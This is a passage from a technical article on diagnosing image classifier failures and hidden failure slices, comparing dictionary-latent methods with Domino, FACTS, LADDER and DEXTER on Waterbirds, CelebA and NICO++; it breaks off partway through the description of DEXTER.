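# Diagnosing image classifier errors and hidden failure slices with dictionary latents

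## Hidden failure groups, spurious cues and sparse dictionaries

An image classifier can score well on average and still fail on a whole kind of picture. If nobody has labelled that kind, the average doesn't reveal the failure. Researchers who look for these hidden groups usually start with Waterbirds, a dataset deliberately built to contain one. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the class in about 95% of the training images, even though it has no bearing on what a bird is. Newer work searches for hidden groups with sparse dictionaries, which are learned lists of visual properties such as water, bamboo or a watermark. A program can check each image for these properties, and nobody has to name them beforehand.

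### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, using that dataset's pixel-level outlines, and pasting them onto landscapes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds appear on land backgrounds.

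CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes, is the other standard test. The task is to classify whether a person's hair is blond, and gender correlates with the label. The imbalance was already in the original photographs, with blond men in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) gives the counts for every split.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
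|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond, man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
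| CelebA | blond, man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the small groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure. They could do this only because they were making the images themselves. CelebA consists of existing photographs, so its groups could not be balanced this way, and its test set has only 180 blond men.

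The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do, a classifier could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only about one percentage point. The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever labelled group the classifier handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the ordinary method of minimizing average loss. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, it reached 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% on the worst group, correctly classifying 74 of the 180 blond men.

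These baselines vary between papers. Luo and colleagues report 73.2% and 44.6% for ordinary training of the same architecture, so the two papers' Waterbirds baselines differ by 13 points. A claimed improvement is hard to interpret without the baseline from the same paper.

In the first experiment, the network that scored 60.0% on its worst Waterbirds group at test time had scored 100% on every group in training. It had fitted even the few awkward training images, so a search for failures among them would have found none. Finding the failures requires an audit set of held-out images with class labels, on which a researcher can examine the classifier's errors.

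### Slices, cues and conflicting groups

A slice is a set of images that share a describable property. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, call a slice hidden when no metadata records the property and nobody can easily extract it from the pixels. In their leading example, models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert as treatment. Such a model often misses patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, and these patients most need a diagnosis. Hospital records may not list which X-rays show a drain.

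A failure slice is a group of images on which the classifier does much worse than average. Eyuboglu and colleagues formally require accuracy inside the slice to be lower than accuracy outside it by more than a chosen margin ε, which they set at 10 points for the classifiers they trained. They also require the slice to be coherent, so that a person who knows the field would recognize what its images have in common. Without that requirement, finding failure slices would be trivial, because the set of all misclassified images has an accuracy of zero but doesn't show what causes the errors.

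A spurious cue is a visual property that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. For collapsed lungs, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) counts as spurious anything that is not itself evidence of the condition but that a classifier could exploit because it correlates with the label. This includes drains, ECG electrodes, surgical clips, text burned into the image and the patient's position.

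In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) call an attribute spurious if it is easier to learn than the class itself and if, among the training images that have it, the share with the most common label reaches a threshold β, typically 0.7 or more. Both backgrounds in Waterbirds pass this threshold, since 1,057 of the 1,241 training images with water (85%) show waterbirds and 3,498 of the 3,554 with land (98%) show landbirds. The familiar 95% figure for Waterbirds is the share of birds shown on their matching background.

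A weakness of the count is that it uses raw shares, which ignore how common the label is in the whole dataset. In CelebA, 98% of men are not blond, well above the 0.7 threshold. But 76% of women are not blond, which also passes, even though women are blond more often than people in the dataset overall, 85% of whom are not blond. Yenamandra and colleagues are surely right to treat only the male attribute as spurious.

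A conflicting group consists of images in which the cue points to the wrong class. Waterbirds has two such groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and CelebA has one, blond men. A classifier that relies on the cue should do badly on these images, so they are the natural target for a method meant to find hidden failures.

Researchers mostly score such methods with Precision@10. The method proposes a slice and ranks images by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the known slice. If the known slice is landbirds on water and nine of the top ten images belong to it, the score is 90%. Eyuboglu and colleagues used this measure to compare slice-finding methods, and Yenamandra and colleagues later used it for conflicting groups. It ignores every image ranked below tenth, which is one of several reasons to dispute what the benchmark scores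 show.

### From image patches to latents

None of these definitions provides a way to find the property, so a dictionary is used to find it. A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose sparse or non-negative combinations approximate a model's activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes an image. The most common way to learn a dictionary is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and another is non-negative matrix factorization.

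The dictionary takes its input from an image encoder, very often that of CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions near each other in one embedding space. The encoder cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a version of CLIP that produces one vector for each patch in a 16 × 16 grid and one for the whole image. We write $z$ for any one of these vectors. The individual coordinates of $z$ rarely correspond to anything a person could name.

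The SAE maps $z$ to a much longer vector $h$ and then tries to get $z$ back:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} z), \qquad \hat z = W_D^{\top} h$$

The encoder matrix $W_E$ compares the patch with a long list of directions, one per latent. ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The resulting vector $h$ contains the latents' activations, each of which measures how strongly that latent is present in the patch. The decoder matrix $W_D$ holds one output direction per latent, and the reconstruction $\hat z$ is the sum of these directions weighted by the activations. Choi and Lim use 16 or 32 times as many latents as $z$ has coordinates, and *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses 49,152.

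With so much room, copying the input would be easy and would teach nobody anything. The loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, adds up all the activations and charges for them at a rate λ, so that a latent stays at zero unless it earns its keep. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a rougher reconstruction. (The loss as Choi and Lim print it puts the penalty on $z$. That is presumably a slip, since $z$ is the input and no training of the SAE can change it. Ma and colleagues put it on the latents, where it does its work.)

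A top-k SAE gets its sparsity by rule. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on construction sites, computes

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_E^{\top}(z - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat z = W_D^{\top} h + b$$

where $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. The study uses $k = 32$. No penalty is necessary, and the training minimizes reconstruction error alone. Suppose four latents get the raw values 2.1, 1.6, 0.4 and −0.3 on some patch. ReLU leaves three of them active. A top-k rule with $k = 2$ leaves only the 2.1 and the 1.6.

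Researchers hope that if only a few latents have to account for each patch, each latent will represent one recognizable thing, but the loss does not guarantee this. The SAE is trained without class labels or captions, so a person or a language model names each latent afterwards, with a label such as "water", by looking at the images on which it is most active.

A classifier's error belongs to a whole image, while the latents so far belong to patches. Choi and Lim bridge the gap by averaging. For latent $j$ and an image with $l$ patch vectors,

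$$\bar h_j = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} h_j(z_i)$$

so that every image ends up with one number per latent. Averaging favours things that cover a lot of the picture. A lake that fills half the patches at an activation of 1 averages 0.5, while a small watermark that covers 8 patches out of 256 at an activation of 4 averages about 0.12. The weaker signal wins because it is bigger, which suits Waterbirds rather well and would suit a search for watermarks less.

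A latent with one number per image can rank images, as a proposed slice does. Choi and Lim compute Precision@10 from this ranking, but they count how many of the ten images that activate the latent most show the known cue.

### What an imperfect latent does to an error rate

The simplest way to diagnose errors with a latent is to compare the classifier's error rate on images where the latent fires with its error rate on images where it doesn't. A latent fires on an image when its averaged activation exceeds some threshold. A made-up example shows what this comparison can and cannot recover.

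The Waterbirds validation set has 933 landbirds, 467 on land and 466 on water. Suppose the classifier gets 2% wrong on land and 30% wrong on water. Suppose also that a latent labeled "water" fires on 420 of the water images and 23 of the land images, perhaps because a pond shows between the trees. The latent is a good water detector, since it fires on 90% of the water images and only 5% of the land images.

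The latent fires on 443 images, 420 with water and 23 with land. The expected number of errors is 420 × 0.30 = 126 on the water images and about 0.5 on the land images, for an error rate of about 29%. The latent does not fire on 490 images, 46 with water and 444 with land. The expected number of errors on these is 13.8 and 8.9, for an error rate of about 5%.

So the true gap of 28 points has shrunk to 24. Most of the damage is on the silent side, where 46 missed water images have more than doubled the error rate. In general, if errors within each background do not depend on whether the latent fires,

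$$\text{observed gap} = (p - q) \times \text{true gap}$$

where $p$ is the share of water images among those where the latent fires and $q$ the share among those where it does not. Here $p$ is 0.95 and $q$ is 0.09. A sloppier latent that fired on half the water images and a fifth of the land images would show error rates of about 22% and 13%, and the gap would be down to 9 points with the classifier exactly as bad as before.

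The even split also makes the method look better than it would on most real audit sets, which are skewed in the way the training data are. On landbirds in the training proportions, 3,498 on land to 184 on water, the original, good latent fires on about 166 water images and 172 land images. The counts are similar because a 5% false-alarm rate on a large group produces about as many hits as a 90% detection rate on a small one. The error rate where the latent fires drops to about 16%, against 2% elsewhere. This halves the gap in error rates, even though the latent and the classifier are unchanged.

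The formula's assumption can also fail in the other direction. A latent will tend to fire on the images where water is most conspicuous, and those may well be the ones that mislead the classifier most. The comparison would then overstate the error rate for all landbirds on water.

### Three questions that come apart

A finding such as "the classifier has a water problem" may describe a cue that is common in the data, a cue the classifier uses, or a group of images it gets wrong. These coincide on Waterbirds, so it is easy to overlook that they can differ elsewhere.

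The frequency of a cue in the training data does not determine whether a classifier uses it. Sagawa and colleagues trained two networks for a single pass over the same Waterbirds images. One minimized the average loss and classified 6.7% of its worst group correctly. The other used their method, group DRO, which minimizes the loss on whichever labelled group is doing worst, and classified 86.0% correctly. Because the training images were identical, counting their backgrounds could not have distinguished the two networks.

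Networks can also learn spurious cues that appear in very few training images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class, then added it to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. They used three standard datasets, each with at least 50,000 training images. When the pattern was strong random noise, one to three altered images were enough for the networks to learn the association. This figure may not carry over to natural cues such as beaches, which vary much more from image to image than a fixed pattern does. Still, an audit that lists only frequent backgrounds could miss a rare one that affects predictions.

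The on/off comparison can show which images a classifier gets wrong, but not why. The classifier may mislabel landbirds on water because of the water, because those backgrounds are brighter, or because of something else that tends to appear with a lake. Testing whether it uses the cue requires an intervention. One option is to suppress the latent, by setting its activation to zero or subtracting its direction, and check whether the prediction changes. This works directly only if the classifier computes its predictions from the activations the dictionary describes. An SAE trained on CLIP describes what CLIP encodes, but the classifier being audited may be a different network.

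Spurious cues do not cause all failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues include slices that fail because the subclass is rare in training, such as photographs taken at night, and slices that fail because many of their training labels are wrong. A latent that fires on night scenes could identify the night slice without indicating a shortcut.

A classifier can also rely on a cue without making errors that reveal it. Choi and Lim raise this objection to every method that starts from failures on test images, since these methods miss the reliance if the test set has no images where the cue conflicts with the label. If every landbird in the invented audit set had stood on land, the classifier would have shown an error rate of 2%, and nobody would have checked whether it relied on water.

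## Clustering errors without a dictionary: Domino and FACTS

The older way to look for a hidden failure group is to cluster images. A researcher turns every image in the audit set into a vector, searches for regions where errors are concentrated, and looks at the images in them. Domino (2022) and FACTS (2023) matter most here because researchers compare newer methods, with or without a dictionary, against these two.

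### GEORGE and Spotlight

GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then clusters the activations of its second-to-last layer separately within each class. One cluster of landbirds might be the ones shown on water. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and small clusters are frequently the groups on which the classifier does poorly. GEORGE therefore deliberately makes too many clusters and then discards the spurious ones.

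The clusters then serve as stand-in group labels for group DRO. Over four image tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true labels.

Spotlight does not divide up the whole space. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the classifier's last hidden layer for one compact region where the loss is high. The region has a centre $\mu$ and a sharpness $\tau$, and an image with features $x_i$ gets the weight

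$$w_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\big)$$

which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 some distance away. An optimizer moves and resizes the region to maximize the weighted average loss, while a penalty keeps the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, the region would shrink onto the single worst image. For image models, d'Eon and colleagues set it at 2% of the dataset, because smaller regions showed no visible theme and the largest took in too much. To find another region, they reduce the losses of the images already covered and search again.

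They tried this on a network that predicts gender from face photographs. The five regions they found contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The images in each of GEORGE's worst clusters for the same network had little in common besides their label. These descriptions are mostly judgments by eye, although the dataset's age and race labels confirmed the demographic patterns.

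### How Domino builds and names a slice

Spotlight uses only the size of the loss, so it cannot distinguish a landbird mistaken for a waterbird from the opposite error. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to separate such errors and replaced the classifier's features with CLIP embeddings. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, so properties that people mention in captions should appear in its embeddings even if the classifier never learned them. Ordinary CLIP suits medical data poorly, so the researchers trained similar models on chest X-rays and EEG recordings paired with doctors' reports.

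With the embeddings in hand, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the audit set as a blend of $K$ clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a mix of true labels $y$ and a mix of predicted labels $\hat y$. The fit maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is cluster $j$ and $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$. An image fits a cluster well if the cluster is common, if the image lies near its centre, and if the image's true and predicted labels are typical there.

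The exponent γ controls how much weight the labels get relative to the embedding. Suppose the classifier calls a landbird a waterbird, and the image is equally close to the centres of two clusters. In the first cluster, 90% of the predictions are "waterbird", and in the second, 50% are. With γ = 1, the prediction term is 1.8 times as large for the first cluster as for the second. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, times as large.

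The weight γ has to be large because the embedding has many more coordinates than there are labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried attaching each image's loss to its embedding before clustering, but this often failed, probably because the other coordinates outweighed the loss. If γ is too high, a cluster may hold one type of error but have no visible theme. If it is too low, the clusters look coherent but the classifier may do well on them.

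Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those whose mix of predicted labels differs most from their mix of true labels. This comparison can miss errors that cancel out. If half of a cluster were landbirds classified as waterbirds and the other half were waterbirds classified as landbirds, both mixes would be 50–50, and the cluster would appear to have no errors even though every prediction in it was wrong. Such a cluster is unlikely in practice because the fit starts from clusters that each contain almost entirely one kind of outcome, such as false positives.

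The last step finds a description. Domino averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase $t$ whose CLIP text embedding $z_t$ has the largest dot product with the difference:

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_t \; z_t^{\top} \left(\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}\right)$$

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for landbirds on water would probably be "bird". For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. Domino can only return phrases from its candidate list, so with this list it can at best partly describe a cue that takes two words to describe.

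### Domino's results, and a table that beats it

To test this on known failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings from CelebA, ImageNet, chest X-rays and EEG recordings. Each setting has a dataset, a network trained on it and a labelled slice on which the network does badly. In 706 settings, a correlation between the class and some other property causes the failure. In the rest, the slice is rare in the training data or has many wrong labels.

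A trained network may also fail on coherent groups that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. The researchers therefore ran a parallel set of tests with simulated predictions. For natural images, the simulated classifier was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, with the other errors scattered at random.

Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For correlation slices in natural images, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 41% of settings and in the top ten in 55%. That is impressive given thousands of candidate phrases, but the top-ranked description was still wrong in most settings.

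The benefit of CLIP is less clear. On simulated predictions for natural images, CLIP embeddings gave a mean Precision@10 of 57%, 9 points above BiT, an encoder trained on images without captions. On trained networks, the two encoders did equally well. Both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points, but by much less on correlation slices. A classifier that relies on water has to encode water, so its own features should do better on those slices.

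The mixture model did best on natural-image slices with rare subclasses or wrong labels, where it averaged 64%, roughly twice the score of the runner-up, GEORGE. On correlation slices, it scored lower than a baseline that does no clustering and treats each combination of true and predicted label as a slice.

The Waterbirds test set shows how a table can do so well. It has 2,255 landbirds on land and 2,255 on water. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that a classifier gets 2% of them wrong on land and 30% wrong on water. It then makes about 45 errors on land and 677 on water, so 94% of the misclassified landbirds are on water. Picking ten of these errors at random would give a Precision@10 of about 94% on average. This high score depends on the even split. In the training proportions of 3,498 on land to 184 on water, the same error rates would give about 70 errors on land and 55 on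 water, and a random pick would average only 44%.

### FACTS amplifies the shortcut before it clusters

A large network can fit the conflicting images one by one, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did on Waterbirds. Its features then mix evidence about the bird with evidence about the background, and the conflicting images may not stand out. In FACTS ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice"), Yenamandra and colleagues address this by deliberately training a second network to perform worse.

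They minimize the usual classification loss plus a heavy penalty on the size of the weights,

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(h_W(x), y)\big] + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $h_W$ is the network with weights $W$ and $L$ is its loss on an image. They also sample the classes equally often, since otherwise such a constrained network could settle for always predicting the larger class. With a large λ, only a simple rule is affordable. A spurious cue, by their definition, is easier to learn than the class, so the simple rule should be the cue, for example that water means waterbird.

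A network with this rule assigns a high probability to the correct class for waterbirds on water and a low one for waterbirds on land. Amplification therefore gives the two groups very different outputs within their class, whereas ordinary training pushes both towards the same confident answer.

Yenamandra and colleagues choose λ without knowing the groups. For each candidate value, they take the network at its peak training accuracy and measure the variance of the correct class's probability within each class. They keep the λ with the largest average variance. If a share $m$ of a class conflicts with the cue, and the two groups' average probabilities differ by $d$, this adds $m(1-m)d^2$ to the variance. Waterbirds on land are 5% of the training waterbirds, so a difference of 0.1 adds about 0.0005 and a difference of 0.8 adds about 0.03.

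FACTS tests its amplification procedure on a version of NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in labelled contexts such as grass, rock or water. The amplified network was 23 points more accurate on training images that followed the cue than on images that conflicted with it, compared with a difference of 0.1 points for an ordinary network. Images were then ranked by how little probability each network gave the correct class. The average precision for finding conflicting images was 0.31 with the amplified network and 0.14 with the ordinary one. Random order gave 0.06.

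FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class, so that a slice of landbirds cannot include waterbirds. The model combines CLIP embeddings with the amplified network's raw output scores. These scores carry more information than the predicted labels Domino uses, because two images can both be labeled "waterbird" when the scores narrowly favor that label for one and strongly favor it for the other. FACTS fits 36 slices per class and lists the least accurate first.

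For NICO++, Yenamandra and colleagues paired each of six classes with one of six contexts at correlation strengths of 75%, 90% and 95%. Each class has five contexts that conflict with its usual one, so there are 30 groups to find. They compared FACTS with Domino and with Failure Directions, which trains a linear classifier per class to predict the audited network's errors. The table gives Precision@10 on the test sets.

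| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure Directions | 90% | 70% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Domino | 100% | 90% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| FACTS | 100% | 90% | 56% | 60% | 62% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, amplification does not improve on Domino, and the arithmetic above suggests that Waterbirds is too easy to show an improvement. (Other papers give different scores for Domino on these datasets.) The evidence for FACTS therefore comes from NICO++, where it more than doubles Domino's score. Failure Directions is at a disadvantage there because it can return only one slice per class. In the 95% version, birds usually appear on grass. The lowest-accuracy slices FACTS found for this class showed birds over water (21% accuracy) and birds at sunset (22%), while a slice of birds on grass had 100% accuracy.

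The output scores account for most of the gain. On the 95% version, a mixture model using CLIP embeddings alone reached 38%, one using the amplified scores alone reached 58%, and one using both reached 62%. Adding only the predicted label to the CLIP embeddings left the result at 38%.

These scores overstate how useful Domino and FACTS would be in practice, because the evaluation uses group labels, which a real user lacks, to pick the best match for each known group from all the slices a method returns. On NICO++, FACTS returns 216 slices for 30 groups. Sorting the slices by accuracy helps the user, since it puts nearly all those dominated by conflicting images at the top. But even the best-matching slice recovered only 34% of its group on average, against 15% for Domino.

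The deliberately weakened network also differs from the classifier under audit. A FACTS slice indicates that the data contain a correlation a simple network would exploit, but someone still has to measure the classifier's accuracy on that slice. Under heavy weight decay, the weakened network would presumably miss a cue that is harder to learn than the class. It might also miss the rare patterns that Yang and colleagues planted, although ordinary networks learned those.

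*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) extends Domino, FACTS and a third method, Bias-to-Text, with heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction, and reports better results for all three on several datasets.

### Do images that fail for one reason lie together?

All these methods assume that images misclassified for the same reason lie close together in the chosen space. According to d'Eon and colleagues, the key idea of Spotlight is that similar inputs tend to have similar representations in a network's final hidden layer.

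Sohoni and colleagues argue for a weak version of this. A classifier's prediction is a fixed function of its last-layer features. If landbirds on water and landbirds on land had exactly the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the two groups are at least partly separable, and a larger gap implies more separation.

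Clustering may not recover groups that are only partly separable. If the groups differ only in their distance from the decision boundary, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, error rates of 2% and 30% mean that their averages lie 2.05 and 0.52 on the correct side of the boundary, or 1.53 apart. If the groups are equally large, even the best dividing line puts 22% of each group on the wrong side. Two equal bell curves less than 2 standard deviations apart also merge into a single hump, so a clustering algorithm might find only one group. Real features can also separate the backgrounds along other dimensions, but the argument does not guarantee this.

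The argument gives no guarantee for Domino because the audited classifier does not compute its predictions from CLIP embeddings. Two groups could have the same distribution in CLIP's embedding space but very different error rates.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested the assumption on failures they had created deliberately. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect squares, mislabelling one to three chosen kinds of picture. The networks were about 99% accurate on validation images outside these blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. A blindspot counted as found if the returned slices together covered at least 80% of it, counting only slices in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that blindspot.

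Domino found only 64% of the blindspots, even though the failures were very stark. Spotlight found 79%, and PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, found 88% by clustering a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features together with its confidence. All the methods did worse as the number of blindspots grew. Many of the misses came from merging two or three separate blindspots into one slice, which suggests that images can lie close together and fail for different reasons.

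Blindspots were much harder to find in real photographs. Plumb and colleagues planted blindspots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks that detect animals, and they lowered both thresholds to 50%. Spotlight found 14% of the blindspots, Domino 38% and PlaneSpot 48%. Domino overtook Spotlight here partly because it uses CLIP, which probably suits photographs better than coloured shapes. Training on wrong labels may produce different failures from those that arise naturally, so these percentages may not apply to natural failures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) includes more encouraging examples from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, in which Spotlight and PlaneSpot both return visually coherent slices.

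However, a visually coherent slice can mislead. Suppose, as Plumb and colleagues do, that a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return the other 10% as a slice. Every image in that slice shows zebras with people and is misclassified, so a user would wrongly conclude that the classifier cannot handle such photographs.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people draw such false conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, along with random sets of misclassified images, and asked them to describe where the model fails. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class.

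Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. That advantage is probably the best evidence in Domino's favour, because nobody had planted these failures.

A slice's coherence barely predicted whether its description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown matched the participant's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Three participants saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices. After clustering, a user therefore needs to write down the suspected property and test it on new images, including ones the model classifies correctly.

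### Clusters and captions cannot be switched off

Domino and FACTS return a ranked set of images, which a person or a language model can describe with a phrase such as "birds on water". That is enough to decide which photographs to collect or label next. Domino also needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on a model available only through an online service. But neither method offers a way to remove the concept of water from the classifier's computation and see whether the prediction changes.

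The captions do not fill this gap. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the captions come from an auxiliary model with no connection to how the classifier reached its answer, so they may misstate the cause. "Water" could be an accurate caption for a slice even if the classifier were responding to the brightness of those backgrounds.

Domino computes something like a direction when it subtracts the class average from the slice average. Failure Directions learns one for each class, also in CLIP's space. If a classifier does not use CLIP embeddings, editing along these directions cannot directly change its output, and the same is true of editing the latents of an SAE trained on CLIP.

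By contrast, GEORGE and Spotlight find clusters in the classifier's own features, so a researcher could subtract the difference between a failing cluster's average and the class average, then recompute the prediction. The result would be hard to interpret. If the cluster was picked for its high loss, part of that difference is the shift towards the wrong class, so removing that difference would tend to correct the predictions whatever had caused the errors.

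A mixture model also assumes that each image belongs to a single cluster, even when its cluster assignments are uncertain. A photograph of a landbird on water at dusk with a watermark in the corner has several properties that might matter, and it can share each with a different set of images. Five independent yes-or-no properties make 32 combinations, more than the 25 clusters Domino fits. A dictionary could represent the five properties with one latent each, and any number of these latents can be active in the same image.

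## Describing failures in words or labelled concepts: LADDER, DEXTER and CB-SLICE

Words are another way to record several properties of one image. A caption can mention the lake, the dusk and the watermark together, and a table of yes-or-no labels can include as many properties as people annotate. Several methods published since 2024 use words or labels to build readable slices without learning a dictionary. LADDER takes its words from captions, DEXTER searches for words that can be used to generate images that activate the classifier, and CB-SLICE uses a fixed list of labelled concepts.

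### LADDER turns captions into hypotheses it can test

Bias-to-Text extracts keywords from captions and gives high scores to those that CLIP places close to a class's misclassified images and far from its correctly classified ones. For waterbirds, "bamboo" gets a high score. HiBug2 starts from a table of attributes, searches all combinations of up to three attribute values, and keeps those on which the classifier's accuracy is below its average for the dataset.

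Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, add a language model, which reads the sentences and proposes what might be wrong. They first fit a linear map that predicts an image's CLIP embedding from the audited classifier's own features. Call the predicted embedding $u(x)$. For each class, they subtract the average over the misclassified images from the average over the correct ones:

$$\Delta = \underset{\text{correct}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; u(x) \;-\; \underset{\text{wrong}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; u(x)$$

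LADDER then retrieves the 200 sentences (100 for medical images) whose CLIP text embeddings have the largest dot product with Δ. The sentences come from machine-written captions for photographs and from radiology reports for chest X-rays. The reports do not have to describe the X-rays being audited.

Because of the order of the subtraction, the sentences describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. For waterbirds, they mention gulls on docks and ducks in the ocean, and for landbirds, birds perched in bamboo forests.

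The language model, GPT-4o, receives these sentences and a short description of the task, such as classifying bird species, but no images. The prompt omits the dataset's name and words such as "water" or "background" that would reveal the answer. GPT-4o returns a list of attributes the classifier may depend on, with five test sentences for each.

To test a hypothesis $H$, Ghosh and colleagues average the embeddings of its five sentences into one vector $\bar t_H$ and score every image in the class:

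$$s_H(x) = u(x)^{\top}\, \bar t_H$$

Images that score below a threshold apparently lack the attribute and form the candidate slice. The slice counts as an error slice if its error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%. For example, the slice of waterbirds without water should consist mostly of waterbirds on land.

On X-rays of collapsed lungs, Ghosh and colleagues found an accuracy of about 98% for patients with chest drains and 31% for patients without them. Their method named this shortcut, which Eyuboglu and colleagues also described, and measured its error rate.

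It is harder to explain why the classifier recognized 97.3% of waterbirds in flight but only 68.6% of the others. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds, so a waterbird's pose should have little to do with what is behind it. The classifier may actually do better on flying birds, but the score measures similarity to sentences about flying birds and may also rise when an image shows open sky or sea.

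Whole sentences can express things that keywords cannot, such as the relative position of two objects. In one artificial dataset, a yellow box was always to the left of a red box in images of one class, but the boxes were placed randomly in the other. LADDER correctly identified that the classifier relied on the boxes' relative position. When Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model patient records and file headers for mammograms, they found a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, a pattern that image captions would be unlikely to mention.

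LADDER reports a higher Precision@10 than Domino and FACTS, with the largest gains on medical images. Its weak point is probably the averaging at the start. If one cause accounts for 95% of a class's errors and another for 5%, the average and the retrieved sentences will mostly reflect the common cause, and the rarer one may never reach the language model.

### DEXTER searches for words that excite the classifier

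LADDER can only find a cue that appears in its sentences. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) finds the words without captions or training images. It needs only the classifier and the ability to compute gradients through it.

The search begins with a phrase containing a blank. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills in the blank, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed phrase. The classifier assigns the image a probability $p_c$ of belonging to the target class $c$, and the loss is $-\log p_c$.

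DEXTER keeps all three networks fixed and trains only a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the phrase to influence BERT's choice of word. Choosing a word is normally a discrete step with no useful gradient, so DEXTER uses an approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, that lets the gradient pass from the classifier back through the picture and the word to the soft prompt.

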